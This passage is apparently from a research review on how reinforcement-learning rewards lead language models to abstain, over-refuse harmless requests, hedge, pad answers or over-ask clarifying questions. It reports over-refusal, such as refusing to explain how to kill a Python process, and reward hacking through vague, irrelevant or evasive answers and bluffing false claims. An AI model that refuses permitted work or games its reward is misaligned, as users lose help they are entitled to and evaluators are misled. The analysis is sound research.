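TruthRL trained models with λ = 1, and they did not stop answering altogether. Wei and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B retrieved documents to consult on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. Training reduced its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without documents, averaged over four benchmarks, its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers fell only slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell further, from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

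Wei and colleagues also found that abstention became more common during training in groups of rollouts that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. The model was therefore learning to treat questions differently, which it could hardly do if a single setting controlled every decision to answer.

The same reward can still fail. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *KARL* to train Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell early in training. With 64 questions per batch, the model came to abstain on every question and stopped learning. Batches of 128 and 256 reduced the early drop in accuracy.

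Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. These were the most common of the groups from which the model can learn anything about abstaining. If six of eight rollouts are wrong and two abstain, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. A smaller reward for abstaining wouldn't help, because normalization produces the same advantages as long as abstaining scores even slightly more than a wrong answer. Early in training, many of these groups push the model towards abstaining before it has had much chance to improve its answers.

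Their own method, KARL, changes the reward depending on whether any rollout in the group is correct. If at least one is, a correct answer earns 1 and both abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use a simple reward that gives abstentions and errors the same score, so groups without a correct answer cannot push the model towards abstaining. In the second, all the questions use the new reward. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

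| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | λ = 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | λ = 1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
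| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL produced more correct answers than the λ = 1 reward in both models. We can also score the trained models by the λ = 1 rule, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. For Llama, KARL scores 26.0 points per hundred questions and the λ = 1 model scores 23.4, so training with the λ = 1 reward missed a policy that scores higher under the same rule. For Qwen, KARL scores 2.1 points and the λ = 1 model scores 6.8, even though the λ = 1 model abstained on 83% of the questions. At least some of those abstentions fit the rule, because a model that knows few of the answers scores higher if it abstains often.

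KARL also encourages more guessing than the λ = 1 rule does. If just one rollout in the group is correct, KARL penalizes abstaining as heavily as a mistake, even if most attempts at that question fail. This probably explains why its Qwen model made almost five times as many errors as the one trained with λ = 1.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjusted the incentive to abstain more gradually. They point out that λ = 1 fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every question. Their method, TIAR, adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that attempted the question. An abstention therefore gains 0.5 when a quarter of the attempts are correct and loses 0.5 when three quarters are.

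Pan and colleagues first tried putting this amount directly into the reward. On hard questions, this raised the group's average score and so reduced the advantage of the rare correct answers, and accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the λ = 1 reward. Adding the amount after normalization avoids this problem. TIAR then beat the λ = 1 reward on 17 of 31 test sets, measured by a score that penalizes both missed and needless abstentions. That is only slightly more than half, and the result comes from one training run of 20 steps on 656 questions. TIAR also boosts abstention most when every attempt in a group is wrong, and Gao and colleagues blame such groups for the abstention trap. The experiment was probably too small to show whether this boost makes a collapse more likely.

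### Why some models kept answering

A model can also avoid learning to stop answering by getting better at the task. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and let it end its response with a number or "I don't know". Before training, 70.1% of its attempts were correct, so answering would break even on average at a penalty of λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model with λ set below and above that value.

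| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Runs | Abstention after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

At λ = 2.93, answering lost points on average at first, but the model was still answering 94% of the problems at the end. Its accuracy on the training problems it attempted rose above the 75% needed to break even within 40 steps. Some of that rise could have come from skipping hard problems, but most of it was probably real improvement, because accuracy also rose, to 79%, in the runs with the mildest penalty, where the model hardly abstained.

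At λ = 9.38, accuracy reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other, well short of the required 90%. The model then stopped answering, even on problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. Che and colleagues found a very similar collapse on a different kind of question, without a forced choice at the first token.

Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving attempts and a safe option that makes attempts rarer. They tested the idea on a logic task in which the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. The model could claim that the conclusion followed and receive a fixed reward without giving a valid proof, or argue that it didn't follow and receive a larger reward if a checker accepted the argument. In control runs, a lottery replaced the checker. It gave the same average reward at the start of training but rewarded arguments at random,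 so the model gained nothing by making better ones.

When the honest option initially earned 95% as much reward as the unchecked claim, all four models trained with the checker recovered from an early decline and ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the problems where the conclusion didn't follow. All four trained with the lottery fell to 1% or less. The two rewards differed only in whether improvement increased the reward, so improvement must have caused the different results. The researchers didn't run a lottery for the mathematics problems, where the evidence for a race is less direct. In the logic task the safe option was a false claim, so the process that makes one model too cautious can teach another to bluff.

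Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how far each model's initial accuracy was from the threshold. The table below compares the experiments. For the λ = 1 runs, the first column of figures is the share of answered questions that the model got right in tests before training.

| Model and questions | Initial accuracy when answering | Accuracy needed | Abstention after training |
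|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics, λ = 9.38 | 70% | 90% | 99% or more |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 50% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents | 39% | 50% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics, λ = 2.93 | 70% | 75% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents | 47% | 50% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 50% | 24% |
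| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | 56% | 50% | 32% |

Retrieved documents moved both models in TruthRL from below the threshold to above it, so answering everything would no longer lose points. Che and colleagues suggest this as one reason for TruthRL's success. On their own mixture, average accuracy was only about 46% even after they corrected for grading mistakes. That was far below the required 82%, and the model had little chance of closing the gap before it stopped answering.

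The table doesn't prove that a larger gap causes a collapse, because a model that knows less should abstain more anyway. A better test is whether the model also stops answering questions it reliably gets right, as happened in Che and colleagues' experiment and in the mathematics runs with the harshest penalty.

Che and colleagues offer two more explanations for TruthRL's success. The first is that at λ = 1, the distortion from normalization doesn't change the threshold, because it replaces the penalty with the same value. This is true, but Gao and colleagues' results show that λ = 1 is not enough to prevent a collapse. Che and colleagues also warn that a rising average reward can be a sign that the model is learning not to answer. That doesn't explain TruthRL's results, because Wei and colleagues also measured correct answers and found that most of them remained.

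How much questions share a readout probably matters too. TruthRL's models learned to abstain in some groups and answer in others. But in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on logic and code, an update on one class of problems initially moved the model's verdict on the other class almost as much as on its own. Those models gave their verdict at the start of each response, as Che and colleagues' model did. A model that reasons before deciding may be better able to treat questions separately, but none of these experiments compares reasoning first with giving the verdict first.

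If the outcome depends on what the model learns first, a developer can help by starting with a lenient reward. On a harder version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers with valid proofs or arguments, then switched to a reward under which an untrained model would have done badly. In three runs, the model's honesty never fell below 67%. When models trained under the second reward from the start, their honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

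KARL's two stages follow a similar plan, and Gao and colleagues found that the first stage can be too lenient. When they used only the right-or-wrong reward in that stage, Llama stopped abstaining completely. The second stage couldn't bring abstention back, because no rollout contained an abstention to reward, and 44.5% of the final answers were wrong.

### Asking for confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the system shows the answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ), and otherwise tells the user that it doesn't know. The developer can then change the threshold without retraining the model.

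The reward for the confidence report is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. This is a form of the Brier score, and honest reporting maximizes the expected reward. If the model's answer is right 70% of the time, a report of 0.2 has an expected squared error of 0.46, while a report of 0.7 has the minimum, 0.21. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), where q is the true probability that the answer is correct, so it shrinks only as the report approaches q. Every rollout contains an answer and a report, so the model can't avoid feedback by declining to answer.

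On hard questions, the confidence score alone can reward a model for getting worse. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence has an expected error of 0.21. If its accuracy fell to 10% and it reported 10% confidence, its expected error would be only 0.09. A separate reward for correct answers prevents this if its weight is greater than 1. With the weight of 2 that Che and colleagues used, the expected total rewards are 1.39 at 30% accuracy and 1.11 at 10%. Che and colleagues note that Damani and colleagues had already trained models on correctness plus a Brier score in 2025, and they add an explanation of why this can work where a penalty fails and how large the reward for correctness must be.

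In a simulation with λ = 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the best policy answered 46.9% of the questions. The model trained with the penalty answered none, and the one trained to report confidence answered 44.2%. Che and colleagues then tested the method on the same mixture of questions that had led the real models to stop answering. Coverage in the table is the share of answerable questions on which confidence passed the threshold.

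| Model | Stage | Coverage | Accuracy | Squared error of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three runs | Start | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 1.5B, three runs | End | 0.78–0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 7B, one run | End | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The smaller model still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have given. Che and colleagues attribute this to how they obtained its confidence. A small linear layer calculated the confidence from the model's internal state after the model had read the question, instead of the model stating a number in words. The layer's estimates were too low for many questions that the model could answer. The 7B model did much better, but only in a single run.

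The researchers haven't tested confidence that the model states in its own words, which may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. All the experiments used short factual questions that a program could grade. If another model grades the answers and sometimes credits hedged ones, the confidence reports will become less accurate. The method also assumes that wrong answers do no harm during training and that the system can withhold them afterwards. Those assumptions suit factual questions better than the dangerous requests for which developers use safety rewards, or agents whose attempts may already have changed something before the system can withhold them.

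Che and colleagues' model had to choose between answering and refusing in its first token, whereas a deployed assistant can decline at any point, in many different ways, or give half an answer. The mathematics runs show that a model can also learn to stop answering when it abstains at the end of a response. It is also unknown whether the pull of the KL penalty disappears in the same way when refusals have no fixed place or wording.

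## When does a safety reward teach a model to refuse, hedge or say less?

A safety reward scores whether a response is harmless. "I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful, so it gets the full score on any prompt, and almost every model can already write it. If safety is the only reward, no answer can score higher than a refusal, whereas a penalty for errors still lets a correct answer score higher than "I don't know".

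A developer may want a model to refuse harmful requests. The problem arises when the model also refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Llama-2 "How do I kill a Python process?", which means stopping a computer program. The model declined to give advice on harming any living being, "including a Python process".

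If a training set contains only harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything scores the same as one that refuses only harmful requests, so the score can't reveal over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, in which models learn to treat harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes as similar. Later training on one kind therefore also changes how the model responds to the other. A method that reduced this similarity also reduced over-refusal, without making the model less safe.

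An early assistant from the AI company Anthropic often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed this to human raters, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. For the next assistant, they replaced the human ratings of harmlessness with an AI's judgements, based on a short list of principles, and trained the model to explain its objections instead of avoiding the subject. They also told the people comparing the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

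### How often models refuse harmless requests

Two benchmarks measure over-refusal. XSTest (2023) matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. OR-Bench (2024) consists mainly of harmless prompts that look like unsafe instructions.

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published an audit of 21 models with publicly downloadable weights. They collected more than 7.1 million responses to prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and two benchmarks about demographic groups. Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. In the table, over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, and harmful compliance is the share of toxic prompts that it answered unsafely.

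| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 1.56% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 4.22% | 0.30% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62% | 11.11% | 8.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 3.78% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.44% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 0.00% | 29.71% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 0.00% | 13.79% |

Across the models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of giving unsafe answers to toxic ones (r = −0.03). Airavata refused four in ten harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B rarely did either. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. But the models differ in their data, skill and training, so the lack of correlation doesn't show that a developer can reduce one model's refusals without making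 it less safe.

The figures also depend heavily on the benchmark. Airavata had the highest over-refusal rate in the audit on OR-Bench but one of the lower rates on XSTest. The two judges agreed closely on which models refused too much (r = 0.99) but much less on which gave harmful answers (r = 0.36), so the last column is less reliable. Many of the models date from 2023 or 2024, and the audit included no proprietary ones, so its results don't show how often today's leading assistants refuse harmless requests.

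Single words seem to trigger some of the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

### Rewarding help with harmless requests

An obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts to the training set and reward the model for helping with them. Suppose 50% of the prompts are harmful, 40% are plainly harmless and 10% are harmless but look harmful. A refusal scores 1 on a harmful prompt and 0.1 on a harmless one, and a helpful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0.8. A model that refuses everything averages 0.55, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 0.90. If it also refuses the harmless prompts that look harmful, its average drops to 0.83. If the training set had no such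 prompts, a tendency to refuse them wouldn't lower the model's average.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. When they used only harmful prompts and a safety reward, the reward quickly levelled off, the responses became much shorter, and the model then refused even harmless requests.

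Their method, called TARS, works as follows:

1. The model first learns to reason about safety from about 3,600 examples that a larger model wrote. This stage is deliberately short, so that its responses stay varied.
2. Reinforcement learning then uses 2,000 prompts, a mixture of harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests and look-alikes from OR-Bench.
3. On a harmful prompt, a moderation program rates the answer for several kinds of harm from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 if every rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest rating.
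4. On a harmless prompt, including the look-alikes, a different model scores how well the answer meets the request.

The researchers varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model more resistant to attacks that try to extract harmful answers, but it also led to more refusals and shorter reasoning. This trade-off appeared within one training method, although the audit found none across different models. When the researchers added the look-alikes, the model refused less and remained about as safe. They measured refusals on XSTest, whose prompts differ from the OR-Bench prompts used in training, so the model hadn't just memorised which prompts to answer.

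Using separate rewards mattered less than rewarding helpfulness at all. When Kim and colleagues scored the harmful prompts with the general preference model instead of the safety reward, the results lay on nearly the same trade-off curve. The main advantage of separate rewards was a wider range of outcomes, including safer models that refused more often.

Training on harmless questions that look unsafe reduces needless refusals only if the reward favours answering them. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. Another also checked the response for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model judged how many outputs exploited the reward. Needless refusals were a major form of exploitation,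 but the figures also include other kinds, such as invented details about the image.

| Model size (parameters) | Reward favouring refusal | Reward that checks the answer | Same reward, with ambiguous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 15.8% |

Checking the answer reduced exploitation at every model size, while Yao's ambiguous prompts increased it. With the reward that favoured refusal, ambiguous prompts raised exploitation from 42.6% to 48.1% in the smallest model. This seems to contradict the TARS result, but TARS used different prompts and rewards. Its prompts included harmless ones that looked harmful, and a preference model rewarded good answers to them. Yao's ambiguous prompts lay near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where even the better reward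 relied on matching keywords.

A model can also become less helpful after its safety score has stopped rising. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), a similar small model received one reward for its reasoning and another for the safety of its answer. Answer safety levelled off early, but the reasoning reward kept driving the updates. Helpfulness on harmless prompts fell and over-refusal got worse, which the safety score alone would not have shown. The researchers attribute this to the two rewards improving at different speeds while a single KL penalty covered both harmful and harmless prompts.

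More recent methods explicitly reward the model for answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a reward of 1.5 for a safe response to a harmful prompt. On a sensitive but harmless prompt, it gives 0.5 for a safe response and another 1.0 for answering the question, so a refusal earns only a third of the available reward. *SAVeR²* (2026) also rewards the model for reaching the same decision in its reasoning and its final answer, which for a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one means deciding to answer.

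### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

All these methods sort prompts into harmful and harmless ones, but many requests fit neither group. A question about a dangerous virus may come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and a general answer may be safe where detailed instructions would not be. In August 2025, OpenAI described a method for such cases that scores the response instead of deciding whether the prompt deserves a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, calculate the reward as

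r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a total of 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6. An answer with seriously dangerous instructions earns nothing, however helpful it is.

The method still allows refusals. The model should answer harmless requests in full and give general information when the details would be dangerous, such as an overview of common car-theft methods. If it can't safely help even in part, it should refuse, explain why and suggest alternatives. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even information that would otherwise be allowed. The helpfulness score therefore rewards either a direct answer or a useful refusal.

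OpenAI compared safe-completions with refusal training in two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model when the user's intention was unclear, and about as safe when it was benign or malicious. Among safe responses, the safe-completion model's were slightly more helpful on benign and unclear prompts, and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones, on a four-point scale.

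Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. However, safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the additional failures were mostly less severe.

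The largest gain in helpfulness came on malicious prompts, where a refusal with an explanation scores higher than a bare one. The gain on benign prompts was small, so the results are stronger evidence that the method makes refusals more useful than that it prevents needless refusals. OpenAI also changed the examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. If the judge scores indirect help too highly, a well-written redirection might still earn a good score on a request the model should have answered directly.

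OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

### Hedging and saying less

A model can also avoid risk by responding to every request but saying very little, and rewards for factual accuracy can encourage this. A common measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a checker can support with evidence. An answer with one true claim scores 100%, while a detailed answer with 30 true claims and 10 false ones scores 75%. Some checkers count only verifiable claims, so a vague remark such as "she had a distinguished career" does not affect the score.

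*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to reduce errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. The researchers tried two additional rewards. One compared the number of claims in the newly trained and original models' answers, and the other asked a judge which answer was more informative. The second reward can fail to encourage detail, because the judge consistently preferred the newly trained model's shorter answers. The judge may have preferred them because the original model's longer answers contained so many false claims.

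*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives less consistent evidence. It reports in its introduction that a reward for factuality alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers. But in its main comparison of rewards, training for precision alone increased the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0.

The formula probably explains the difference. The precision reward in this comparison was F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer whose only claim is supported earns 0.5, while an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 earns 0.73. The reward therefore already favoured longer answers, although Chen and colleagues added the 1 only to avoid dividing by zero.

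Another easy way for the model to score well was to add true statements that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details about his work were "not readily available", and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

To prevent this, the researchers added a relevance term, which adds a bonus to the reward if a judge prefers the answer over one from a reference model. They also tested a term for detail, the logarithm of 1 + F. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with weights in brackets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's.

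| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance (0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision + detail (0.01) + relevance (0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision + detail (0.1) + relevance (0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

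Rewarding detail but not relevance gave the highest precision and the least preferred answers. Adding a relevance reward to the precision reward lowered precision by less than two points and made the answers better than the original model's. But when detail had a large weight, the model included irrelevant facts again, even with the relevance reward.

But in an independent test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one base model with five published methods, including Chen's, and found no substantial improvement from any of them. They ran each method only once and on smaller budgets than the original researchers. They gave Chen's method about a tenth of its original training, so their result can't rule out larger gains from the full version.

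Another of the five methods, FAITH, shows how misleading precision can be. It raised precision from 35.1% to 37.4%, the highest of any method, by cutting the average number of claims in the model's biographies from 27.6 to 0.6.

A shorter or more cautious answer can still be an improvement. Before training, the model in Chen's experiments averaged 22.1 unsupported claims per answer. Removing them would make the answers much shorter without taking away anything supported. Admitting uncertainty is also right when the model doesn't know something or the evidence is mixed. An answer gets worse when the model leaves out relevant facts it could have given correctly, so researchers should count relevant, supported claims instead of words.

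### How to tell whether the reward is to blame

A high refusal rate or a short answer doesn't show that the reward caused it. The best test is to train the same starting model on the same prompts and change only the reward. Yao and colleagues' comparison of rewards comes close to this and gives good evidence that a reward favouring refusal increased exploitation.

They also checked whether training created the failures or left old ones in place. For each prompt, they compared the reward for the trained model's output with the reward for the starting model's output. In several experiments, failures were more common on prompts where the reward had risen than among all the outputs, which suggests that the failures themselves raised the reward. The pattern appeared even with the better reward, at both the smallest and the largest model size.

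The stage before reinforcement learning also needs checking. FAITH first trains the model on short reference answers, then applies a reward that accepts fragments of those answers. Both stages could encourage one-word responses. Amatya and colleagues tested the models before and after the final stage of training and found little difference for any of the methods, so most of the shortening had probably happened before the reward was applied.

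## Does rewarding clarifying questions make a model ask too many?

A clarifying question, like a refusal, is easy to produce and breaks no constraint. But a question also lets the work continue, and the user's reply may make success more likely. Rewarding questions can therefore improve the result, or it can teach the model to hand the work back to the user.

Researchers have observed moderate over-asking in trained models. In the clearest case, a coding agent averaged 4.65 questions when asking carried no penalty, and about half of them were poor. The extreme case, in which a model keeps asking questions to collect a bonus, is mostly a prediction. Researchers expected trouble, so none of the experiments below gave a flat bonus for every question without adding penalties, limits or tests of usefulness.

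### When a question is worth asking

A useful question raises the chance of success by enough to justify the user's effort. Suppose success is worth B, the chance of success is p₀ without the question and p₁ with it, and answering costs the user c. The value of the question is

B(p₁ − p₀) − c

If success is worth 1 point and a question raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, the question is worth asking as long as the burden of answering it is less than 0.2 points. Asking the user to repeat a detail leaves the chance at 0.5, so it only wastes the user's time.

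Now suppose each question costs the user 0.1, but the training reward ignores that cost and adds a flat bonus of 0.05 per question.

| Behaviour | Chance of success | Value to the user | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Ask the useful question | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Ask five worthless questions | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Ask the useful question and five worthless ones | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

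Five worthless questions earn as much reward as the useful one, and they are easier to produce because the model doesn't have to work out what is missing. If the reward also subtracted the burden on the user, each worthless question would lower the total reward by 0.05. But if it subtracted more than 0.25 per question, even the useful question would lower the total.

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) test whether a model can identify which item in a shop a customer means. A correct choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1, with a limit of three questions. A correct choice scores 2 points more than a wrong one, so a question raises the expected score if it improves accuracy by more than five percentage points. If four jackets fit the description, a random guess averages −0.5 points, while asking two questions that identify the jacket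 and then answering earns 0.8. Two thirds of the original training conversations need no question, so a model that always asks loses points on those. They also trained a separate component to choose between a proposed question and a proposed answer, and it chose the right number of questions more consistently than GRPO did.

No single penalty for asking questions suits every user. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on rewards with adjustable numerical penalties, so the same model can ask more or less often as the penalties change.

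### What happens when questions are free

The best evidence on over-asking comes from a study Sun and colleagues published in November 2025. They started with precisely described software and research tasks and had a language model rewrite each description to keep at most one key detail. The average software request shrank from 194 words to 11. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, then played the user and answered questions from the original description. Each simulated user had one of 20 preferences about the interaction, such as wanting no questions or wanting at least three. Training used 12 of these preferences with vague prompts, along with some precise prompts.

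The reward sums terms for the result, the questions and the user's preference. The small bonus for easy questions applies once per conversation, so asking ten earns no more than asking one. The penalties apply to every question that the user can't usefully answer or that requires extra work. The algorithm clips the total to between 0 and 1 before calculating advantages. This weakens the penalties when the task fails, because a total that is already 0 can't fall further.

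In preliminary runs, the researchers compared three ways of scoring questions.

| Scoring of questions | Questions asked | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The agent asked the most questions when it received no bonus for asking, so it asked too many because there was no penalty for asking. The penalties removed nearly all the poor questions but also most of the good ones, and the small bonus brought back a few good ones.

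In the main runs, the average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 during training, mostly because the agent asked more easy ones. Questions that the user couldn't usefully answer became more common, then less common. When the researchers removed the question term, both kinds of poor question kept increasing.

The next table shows how the three terms affected one another in a task where the agent had to find the functions responsible for a software problem. The F1 score measures how well the agent's list of functions matched the correct list. An easy conversation is one in which the agent required no unnecessary effort from the user.

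| Training reward | F1 score | Easy conversations | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Success and preference | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Success and questions | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on all three terms gave almost the same F1 score as training on success alone, so the agent didn't have to give up success to ask better questions. When the developers left out a term, the agent did worse on what that term rewarded. For example, without the preference term, it followed fewer preferences than it had before training.

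The agent also learned when to ask. On the software task, the share of vague requests that led to a question rose from 50% to 100%, while the agent still rarely asked about precise ones. In a comparison without questions, the F1 score was 64.5 on precise requests and 44.1 on vague ones. The agent that could ask scored 56.3 on vague requests, closing a little over half of the gap. On a harder software repair task, training raised success on vague requests from 29% to about 36%, but success on precise requests fell from 55.8% to about 53%, a drop small enough that it could be chance.

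Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in systems of several AI agents, where a small model can interrupt the messages between agents to ask a question. With a penalty for repeated questions, the system was 3% slower than one without the model. Without the penalty, it was 18% slower, and accuracy on a programming benchmark fell from 83.6% to 81.3%. The delay is only indirect evidence of extra questions, but the drop in accuracy suggests that leaving repeated questions unpenalized can also make results worse.

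### Paying for what a question achieves

Instead of setting a price, a developer can reward a question for the information it obtains. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to question the user while a separate agent handles customer-service tasks. The reward is

R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

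Here G is a description of what the user really wants, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the user's answer. P is the probability that the questioning model assigns to the description. If the question and answer raise the typical probability per token from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is log 1.2, or about 0.18. A question that adds nothing earns about 0, the same as not asking, and a distracting one can earn a negative reward.

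The table shows how often the agent system called the questioning model and how often the task succeeded. The success rates average the results for a shop and an airline.

| Questioning model | Calls per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Trained on a judge's rating of question quality | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Trained on the likelihood after the answer only | 2.4 | 12.8% |
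| Trained on information gain | 1.3 | 17.8% |

The model asked too many questions even before training, and they didn't help. Training on information gain cut its clarifying calls by more than two thirds. Training on the judge's ratings worked less well, probably because a well-phrased question can score highly without helping. The gain in success is less certain than the fall in calls, because the test included only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Even with the full description, the agent succeeded only 18% of the time, so questions had little room to improve the result.

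A reward for information gain has no term for the user's effort. A question that makes the goal very slightly clearer still scores higher than asking nothing, so the reward discourages worthless questions but not those whose small benefit isn't worth the effort.

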